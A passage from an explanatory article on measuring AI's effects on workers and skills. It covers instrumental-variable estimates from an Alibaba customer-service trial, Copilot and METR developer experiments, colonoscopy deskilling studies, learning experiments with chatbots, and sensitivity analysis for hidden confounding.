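| Time to identify the customer's problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
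| Average rating out of 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customers returning with the same issue within three days | No change | No change |

Access saved only 3.2 seconds on identifying the problem and 5.7 seconds on a chat of nearly eight minutes. The 32.3% figure overstates the gain in speed because it is a logarithmic coefficient read directly as a percentage. The exact conversion is about 27.6%.

Customers were slightly happier but no less likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what Alibaba allowed workers to offer.

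To test exclusion, the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use, the researchers looked at workers who had the assistant but never used it. Access should have no effect on these workers, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. This is fairly convincing for speed, because the time they took to identify a problem rose by an estimated 1.0%, while it fell by 8.2% across the whole group. The test is not convincing for ratings. The estimate for workers who never used the assistant was +0.039, almost the same as the +0.042 for everyone with access, but with a wider margin of error, so access could have raised ratings in some way other than through use.

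### Gains at the bottom and losses at the top

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their average rating before the trial. The effects on ratings differed sharply:

| Fifth, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used the draft | Access (ITT) | Use (LATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | +0.81 | +2.14 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.32 |
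| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Highest | 18.3% | −0.28 | −1.51 |

The assistant helped all five fifths identify problems faster, but whole chats became significantly shorter only in the lowest and middle fifths. In the highest fifth, access raised the share of customers who returned within three days by 0.9 percentage points, and the LATE of using the assistant was 4.1 points.

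The researchers think the assistant disrupted the way top performers juggle several chats. The LATE estimates for this group show 8.6% slower replies and 23.8% more time spent in other chats, although the second figure is only weakly significant. The delays occurred mostly in the later stages of a chat, when the draft was no longer needed. Excessive trust in the AI is a less likely cause, because top performers used it in fewer than one in five chats.

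Part of the pattern may come from how the workers were sorted. Someone can land in the lowest fifth after a month of unusually angry customers, then do better the next month with or without AI. Someone who reached the highest fifth through luck will tend to slip back. Comparing workers with and without the assistant inside each fifth would remove this regression to the mean, since it would affect both groups equally. But the published regressions list effects for each worker and each day, and none for how each fifth would have changed without the assistant. Among workers with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of access is 0.81, so the whole gain is counted as an effect of access and none of it as regression to the mean.

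The LATEs by fifth are also extrapolations, because they describe a move from using the draft in no chats to using it in all of them, which few workers made. Taken literally, they imply that full use would lift the lowest fifth from 2.18 to about 4.3, above the highest fifth's starting average of 4.0. The study's best evidence that the assistant made some good workers worse is the rise in returning customers among top performers, which is less likely to reflect regression to the mean because the study sorted workers by ratings, not returns.

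### What the log alone would have shown

Because top performers used the assistant less, comparing chats with and without the draft would mix its effect with the workers' skill. Ni and colleagues don't publish such a comparison, but we can roughly estimate its result by weighting each fifth's average rating before the trial, when nobody had the assistant, by how often that fifth later used or didn't use the draft. If all fifths handle equally many chats, the "with draft" average is 3.01 and the "without draft" average is 3.26.

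The gap of −0.25 is due entirely to selection, and it is larger in size than the estimated benefit of use, a LATE of 0.18. Adding the two gives about −0.07, so an analyst would report that the assistant slightly lowers ratings. The real selection gap is probably smaller, because a single month's ratings exaggerate lasting differences between workers, but it would still make a helpful tool look worse than it is.

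The paper's closest equivalent to a naive comparison is a before-and-after comparison of workers who got the assistant. Their average chat became 27 seconds shorter, nearly five times the 5.7-second effect of access estimated from the experiment. Their ratings rose by 0.11, compared with an intention-to-treat estimate of 0.042. Most of these workers had been in the job for only four or five months, so they were probably still improving.

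Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) also contains both kinds of comparison. The company recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, gave a randomly chosen 400 of them access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents by choice. These voluntary adopters produced more research than non-adopters. The researchers randomly given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

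Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, and people who choose a tool may benefit more from it than people who are given it. But the adopters' higher output is clearly a poor guide to what access would do for everyone else. The study also shows that access can be a weak instrument when other AI is easy to get. Among those given Claude Code, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. Dividing by that 9-point difference would multiply the estimated effect of access, and its error, by about 11. The exclusion restriction would also fail, because the same access increased the use of AI for analysis and robustness checks.

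### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Sixty-six large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave about half of them a licence at random. Microsoft's logs recorded how the workers spent their time for up to 24 weeks, but not what they wrote.

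Over 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained 12%. In an ordinary log, differences between firms in training or management could therefore confound estimates of the effect of use. The researchers avoided this by comparing workers with and without licences at the same firm.

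For the LATE, they had to decide what counts as use. They chose using Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the firm handed out licences:

| Hours a week | Average before | Licence (ITT) | Regular use (LATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Working blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

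Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. Dillon and colleagues suggest that meetings did not change because shortening them requires colleagues to agree, whereas people can reorganise their own inboxes.

The cutoff at half of the weeks creates a problem for exclusion. Someone who used Copilot in 40% of weeks counts as a non-user, yet may have saved time on email in those weeks. The division then credits that saving to the regular users. The two email estimates imply that a licence raised regular use by about 1.29 / 3.56 = 0.36. Suppose it turned 36% of workers into regular users who save 2.5 hours a week, and another 55% into occasional users who save 0.7. The ITT would be

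0.36 × 2.5 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 1.285

and dividing by 0.36 would give about 3.6 hours, the published figure, although regular users save only 2.5. If any use at all counted, the LATE would instead be about 1.29 / 0.9 = 1.4 hours, or somewhat more because some control workers also obtained licences. The ITT of 1.3 hours does not depend on where the researchers draw the line.

### Why the LATE is not the effect of a suggestion, or of lost skill

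Alibaba randomised access to the assistant by worker rather than by draft, so its LATE covers everything that came with using the assistant over a working day, including effects outside the moment of acceptance. For example, when workers used the assistant, they replied 8.0% faster in the closing stage of a chat, where it no longer offered drafts. Time saved in one chat could also help a customer in another, where the worker ignored the draft and the log records no AI use. To measure the effect of single suggestions, a firm would have to show or hide them at random. This would give the effect of seeing a suggestion, as in the Dane County bail trial. Estimating the effect of accepting one would again require the exclusion assumption, here that seeing a suggestion affects the outcome only through acceptance.

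The LATE also gives more weight to people whose use changes most. Suppose that, when given access, one worker uses the AI on 90% of tasks and another on 10%. Using it on every task would raise the first worker's score by 2 points and lower the second's by 8. Access therefore changes their scores by +1.8 and −0.8, an average gain of 0.5 points. Dividing this by their average use, 0.5, gives a LATE of 1 point. But requiring both to use the AI on every task would change their scores by +2 and −8, an average loss of 3 points.

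The Alibaba results can't isolate deskilling because the workers with access still had the assistant when customers rated them. The results therefore combine the assistant's immediate help with any change in the workers' skill, and dividing by take-up doesn't separate the two.

The same calculation would work for skill if both groups took an unaided test at the end. If access had lowered unaided scores by 1.2 points and 60% of workers had used the AI, the LATE on skill would be −2 points. Ni and colleagues leave deskilling to future research, but experiments that take the AI away before testing people can measure it directly.

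### Developers who won't work without AI

Random assignment removes selection only among the people and tasks that enter the experiment. In METR's trial, selection returned before the draw, because some software developers stayed away or held back tasks to avoid working without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report results from 57 developers, ten of them from METR's earlier study, and more than 800 tasks. The draw assigned permission to use AI, not use itself, so the results are ITTs:

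| | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed developers down in the first study and probably sped them up in the second, but both of the later intervals include zero.

The missing tasks may be the ones where AI helps most. One developer told METR they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 by hand.

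Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut five of them to 5 hours each and the other five to 9.5 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial's estimate will be a 5% saving, which is correct for those tasks but far below the saving across all ten.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the cut in pay probably made the bias worse.

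After the draw, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly abandon the longest tasks, the no-AI group is left with shorter ones, and AI again looks less helpful than it is. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI.

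METR's argument about the direction of bias assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, though METR warns that developers' reports of large speed-ups can be unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a later blog analysis, tests this assumption with the trial's data. Before each task was randomized, developers had estimated how long it would take with and without AI. AI cut task time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, by 5% on the other tasks, and by 6% across the whole sample.

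So the developers' predictions seem to contain some information, which supports METR's view. But the evidence is weak, because TFD reports no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff after noticing that higher cutoffs produced larger differences.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% speed-up. To see how much selection might matter, TFD then assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This gives a speed-up of about 20%. TFD presents this estimate as a rough exercise rather than a best guess, and it depends heavily on treating every missing developer like the one who gained most. We can't tell from the submitted tasks whether that is realistic.

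Assigning each developer to use AI on all their tasks or on none would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But METR expects that even more of them would then refuse to take part. It has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

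## What happens to performance when the AI is taken away

Researchers have rarely tested how experienced professionals perform after AI is taken away. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

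In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The AI in this study marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres installed the AI in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared roughly three months before installation with three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

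| Adenoma detection rate | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% of 795 examinations | |
| After it arrived | 22.4% of 648 examinations | 25.3% of 734 examinations |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the estimate.

Taobao workers chose when to ignore the AI's draft, but in Poland the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI, so they could not save it for difficult patients. Examinations with and without AI in the second period should therefore be comparable. However, the difference between them (25.3% with AI, 22.4% without) only shows how much the AI helps doctors who already use it, and it could be due to chance. The skilling effect is the difference between the 22.4% and the rate the same doctors would have achieved that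 winter had they never used the AI. Nobody observed that rate, so the autumn's 28.4% is used instead, and anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the drop.

### What else changed that winter

The winter patients were more often men (45.4%, up from 38.0%) and more often sedated. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both changes would normally raise detection. The patients were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But age alone can't explain the result, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, and the median age only fell from 62 to 59.

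The reason for the examination is harder to rule out as an explanation. It was unknown for 35.1% of patients in the first period and 39.8% in the second, and the adjustment only separated patients with alarming symptoms from everyone else. This division is crude because "everyone else" includes people under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, who are much more likely to have new growths. However, detection fell in all five recorded categories, including "unknown", although none of these falls was significant by itself. The patients within a category may also have changed, because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists.

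The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors. But these figures exclude the screening examinations that stopped in January, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. The change in patients is a more serious concern than the workload.

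Detection with the AI on was also lower than unaided detection had been in the autumn, though not significantly. Detection would have fallen both with and without AI if the winter patients had fewer adenomas or if doctors had become less attentive in general, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. Detection fell further at centres with higher initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason. That could explain the differences between centres, but it explains the overall fall poorly, because the researchers did not pick the centres for their high detection rates.

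Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues use almost the same argument to dismiss ordinary changes over time, saying that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. If so, the AI was also unlikely to have cost them much skill. A change in attention is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment which found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If doctors got used to waiting for the AI's marker, they might search less carefully on days without it, and recover once they stopped using the AI altogether.

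Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published reply to the study, prefer to call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. However, the Polish data do not show that doctors got better at anything else. For example, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06.

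In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that the study's detection rate does not count. The original researchers agree that the loss could be larger for these. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a before-and-after comparison with 19 doctors, and call for trials.

They also point out that if using AI lowers unaided detection, trials that compare the same doctors' examinations with and without AI will overstate its benefit. The AI added 2.9 points to that winter's unaided rate, but detection with the AI was still 3.1 points below the autumn's.

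### A Norwegian trial finds no clear loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 examinations. Its outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

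| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, though, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is evidence against a big lasting loss, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

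The less experienced doctors' detection rate seems to have improved from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this is mostly because two doctors with above-average detection did 26% of the group's examinations before the AI and 51% after it. The odds ratio, which accounts for differences between doctors, is close to 1.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker would lower detection among the Polish doctors but might wear off among the Norwegians. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed small growths, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before.

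The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI. On average, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the less experienced doctors. Any improvement from practice in that time could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

A Japanese study has the same weakness, because it lasted three years, which is long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring.

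A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), observes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would affect assisted performance rather than cause deskilling, but the cancer finding shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on which growths the researchers count.

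### Ten minutes of fractions

Randomised experiments supply the missing comparison group, but most are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with American adults recruited online. Participants practised on a series of problems, either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more without it.

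| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

The first result is unreliable because the researchers excluded 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. They dropped people who failed attention checks or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with the AI could meet the practice requirement by copying its answers.

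A rough calculation shows how much dropout could matter. Suppose a quarter of all participants were weak or uninterested and would have solved 10% of the final problems, while the rest would have solved 73%. The AI group would average about 59% even if the AI had no effect, because most of its weak members stayed in. Its observed average was 57%.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second version by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. The exclusion rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared before the final test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The effect shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

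In these experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot each problem and its solution in advance. A participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply, so the experiments may have tested the effect of an answer key more than the effect of AI. Supplying the solutions probably made little difference to accuracy, because GPT-5 could almost certainly have solved these fraction problems itself. But supplying the problems spared participants effort that AI users usually have to make. At work, people usually have to explain the problem, supply the background and check the result, which gives them some practice. The experiments are therefore closest to tools that offer a finished answer unprompted, such as a coding assistant that completes the line at the cursor.

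A control group given a printed answer key would have shown whether the chatbot does more harm than having the answers does. The distinction may not matter much to an employer whose staff can get answers this easily.

Effort may also explain part of the fall. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, and they could skip any problem. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if everyone who skipped would otherwise have answered correctly, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the 6-point gap. But people can also try less hard without skipping. The final test came immediately after the AI was removed, so we can't tell whether people did worse because of a lack of practice, annoyance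 or a brief slump in effort.

After the second experiment, participants with the AI reported how they had used it:

| Main use of the AI | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% |

The people who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the control group, although both groups had practised without help. Most of that lead is probably due to selection. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but three easy questions are a very rough measure of skill and a poor measure of motivation. The same kind of selection could have lowered the score of those who asked for answers, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe.

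### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who were learning something new, whereas the people in Liu's experiments already knew how to add fractions. They recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several operations at once. According to InfoQ (2026), everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz. All could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant.

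Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though it is often reported as "17% lower". The effect is 0.74 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3 given 26 people in each group. It is therefore fairly certain that using AI lowered scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Using AI did not make them significantly faster.

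Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, carried out this research, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result. However, the quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the developers who had used AI would have caught up after a few more days with Trio. None of the developers knew Trio at the start, so the danger is that they never learn it, which Greengrass calls never-skilling, rather than that they lose a skill they had.

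Developers who used the AI to ask about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who delegated the code to it scored below 40%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment supports only the average effect of having the AI, and that the comparison between kinds of use is descriptive. Developers who were already struggling might have delegated more and also scored worse.

### Students who learned more with AI

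Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI they liked. All the students then took a test without help, and about a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

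| Test without AI | Control group | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after learning | 56.3% correct | +6.7 points |
| A week later | 49.5% correct | +5.1 points |

Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations and are statistically significant. About 68% of the students with access used the AI, so the estimated effect of use on first-test scores, 10.0 points, is larger than the effect of access. In essays written without AI a week later, students who had had access also wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, although their overall grades were not significantly higher.

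Cheating might account for some of the immediate gain, because students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains at most 2.2 points of the 6.7-point gain. The result a week later is more convincing, because it came from a separate session and measured what the students remembered.

The students and the developers probably got opposite results because the AI replaced different kinds of work. Developers learn a library largely by writing code with it, and the AI could write that code for them. The students were tested on facts and concepts, which they could learn by reading. AI access cut the share of their time spent writing by 5.3 percentage points and raised the share spent reading and searching by 4.4. The AI took over some of the drafting, so they had more time for the material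 on the test.

This depended on the setting. The students had little else to do with the time they saved, and they spent as long on the task as the control group. Contractor and Reyes warn that their estimates measure learning per unit of time, and that students in ordinary courses may use AI to finish sooner. Employees who save time with AI will usually get another task instead of time to read.

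The researchers also used the chat logs to separate "augmentation" users, who worked with the AI, from "automation" users, who had it do the work. On the test a week later, the estimated gains were 0.29 standard deviations for augmentation users and 0.19 for automation users. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Automation users wrote much better essays than the control group while they had the AI, but no better ones without it, so assisted performance was again a poor guide to unaided performance. But students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't show that augmentation caused better learning.

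Other experiments have found gains. In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI during training raised later unaided accuracy from 0.678 to 0.710. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The learners had to produce every reply themselves, so the AI could not do the exercise for them.

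Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average covers very different tools, including AI tutors with restrictions and teacher-guided sessions, so it doesn't predict the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Fan describes a trial of an unrestricted chatbot with about a thousand high-school students. Access to the chatbot, a basic GPT-4 tutor, raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%, a drop that the practice log alone would not show.

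### People who asked for help with logic puzzles

Experiments can also produce misleading comparisons when researchers group people by what they chose to do. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people worked alone in the first and last of three phases. In the 20-minute middle phase, some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to have no AI, 39 to give up more points per reveal and 43 to give up fewer.

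In the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and the others placed 3.86. The second group combines all 42 people who had no AI with 33 who had it but never used it. The two groups therefore differ partly because of random assignment and partly because some people chose not to use the AI.

Initial speed doesn't seem to explain the gap between people who asked for help and those who never did. Those who never asked started at 2.03 objects a minute, and combining the published group averages gives a starting speed of about 2.1 for those who asked. Selection could still play a part, because the groups may have differed in how quickly they learned. Someone who is slow to spot the patterns in the puzzles gets stuck more often in the middle phase, so they have more reason to ask for help and will also be slower at the end. A test of initial speed wouldn't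 reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how quickly people learn.

The random assignment gives a fairer comparison:

| Group | Gain in objects per minute, first to last phase |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| High-priced AI | 1.66 |
| Low-priced AI | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that low-priced AI help reduces learning, but the difference between no AI and low-priced AI would not pass a conventional significance test. Participants got better at the puzzles on average, so at worst the AI slowed their progress. The groups were about equally accurate at the end but differed in how long they took.

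To separate prior ability from the change in skill, the study uses a statistical model in which ability is a hidden quantity, θ. Higher ability makes answers more accurate and faster:

accuracy = μ_A + θ + noise

log response time = μ_R − θ + noise

The first phase gives an estimate of initial ability, θ₁, and the last phase an estimate of final ability, θ₃. The difference is the change in skill, δ = θ₃ − θ₁, which the model relates to initial ability and to "solo share", the proportion of time in the middle phase that a person worked before asking for help:

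δ = α₀ + α_θ θ₁ + α_solo Solo + noise

Suppose two people both end with an ability of 0.9, but one started at 0.6 and the other at −0.4. A final test alone would not distinguish them. The model uses their gains, 0.3 and 1.3, and adjusts for the tendency of people who start with lower ability to improve more (α₀ is 0.668 and α_θ is −0.531). With an average solo share, the expected gains would be about 0.35 and 0.88, so the first person learned slightly less than expected and the second a good deal more.

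People who worked alone for longer tended to gain more than expected (α_solo = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The researchers found no relationship when they used the number of requests instead of solo share. This fits the idea that people learn by trying a problem before they get help, however often they ask.

But the model's adjustment for initial ability doesn't remove selection. Of two people with the same initial ability, the faster learner would both work alone for longer and improve more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* therefore describes the link as an association. An experiment could test the idea directly by making randomly chosen people wait before they can ask for help.

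### From minutes of practice to months of work

The studies differ in the skill they tested, how long people used the AI and what it did for them:

| Study | Skill | Time with AI | Kind of help | Later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Established | About three months, on some days | Marks suspicious spots | Lower, but without a control group |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Established | About 100 examinations or more for each doctor | Marks suspicious spots | No significant change |
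| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Basic arithmetic | About 10 minutes | Full answers on request | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | New | Two coding tasks | Writes and explains code | 0.74 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | New | Up to 35 minutes | Any chatbot | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | New | 20 minutes | Reveals part of the solution | Smaller gain with cheap help, but uncertain |

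When people are learning a new skill, how well they perform once the AI is taken away depends less on whether they had AI than on whether it did the part of the task they needed to practise. This explanation fits most of the experiments, but it comes largely from comparing studies that also differ in their participants, tests and incentives.

The table has no randomised evidence on established skills from people who used AI for months. The short experiments can't fill this gap, because they mostly measure how much people learn in one sitting. A doctor with 27 years' experience can learn little about spotting adenomas in half an hour. The doctor's ability might decline with less practice, but that may take much longer to show.

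We also can't estimate the effect of long-term use by multiplying the short-term effects. If ten minutes with a chatbot lowers the next score by 6 points because people feel less like making an effort, the effect may be gone by the next morning, and a year of use might do no more harm than a day. If it lowers the score because people missed some practice, the loss could grow with every session until they practise again. An immediate test can't distinguish these explanations. Testing people again after a break would help, but among the experiments in the table only Contractor and Reyes did so, and they found a gain.

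An experiment with two tasks also ends too soon to show how people's habits change over months. A developer who doesn't understand Trio on the first day may have to learn it in the second week, when the AI's code breaks. Another developer may never need to learn it, and may delegate more each month.

The longest exposure was among accountants in a 2018 study, described by Scientific American, who had relied on an automated system without AI for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. So experienced professionals can lose skills they stop using, at least over a decade. But the accountants' software did those tasks for them, whereas the Polish doctors examined every patient themselves, with or without the AI. An employee who accepts some suggestions and rejects others is somewhere in between. The three-month experiment with patent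 lawyers is closer to that kind of work. The senior lawyers showed no sign of losing skill, but three months is short compared with a career.

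## How much hidden confounding a result can withstand

Analysts use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole estimate. The simplest form runs the earlier bias formula backwards. Suppose accepters score 4 points lower than other workers on a later unaided test. If the AI had no effect and skill is the only confounder, then

γ(p₁ − p₀) = −4

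where γ is the difference between strong and weak workers' scores, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of strong workers among accepters and among everyone else. If γ is 20 points, p₁ − p₀ must be −0.2. So an imbalance of 20 percentage points explains the entire gap, for example if 40% of accepters are strong compared with 60% of the others. If γ were 8, the imbalance would have to be 50 points, and if it were under 4, no imbalance would be enough.

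The analyst then has to judge whether an imbalance of 20 points is plausible. At Taobao, the highest-rated fifth of workers used the AI's draft in 18.3% of chats and the lowest-rated fifth in 39.3%. If the two groups handled equally many chats, the top workers would account for 32% of the groups' chats that used the draft and 57% of those that didn't, an imbalance of more than 20 points. The imbalance across all staff would be smaller because these groups are the two extremes, but a 4-point gap would still be weak evidence of deskilling.

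### Measuring the strength of a confounder

The main published tools ask the same question but measure the confounder's strength in different units. Rosenbaum's bounds, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, use the odds of treatment. Take two workers, i and j, with the same recorded characteristics and probabilities πᵢ and πⱼ of accepting. The method assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] / [πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

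Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. Suppose a firm pairs 100 workers who accepted AI suggestions with 100 similar workers who did not, and the accepter has the lower unaided score in 65 pairs. If the AI has no effect and Γ = 1, the accepter has a 50% chance of scoring lower in each pair, and the chance of 65 or more such pairs is about 0.2%. With hidden confounding, the accepter's chance of scoring lower can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). The chance of 65 or more such pairs can then rise to about 4% at Γ = 1.25 and 18% at Γ = 1.5, so moderate confounding could explain the result. For comparison, the odds of using the draft at Taobao differed by a factor of 2.9 between the lowest- and highest-rated fifths.

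The E-value, proposed by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2017, uses risk ratios:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

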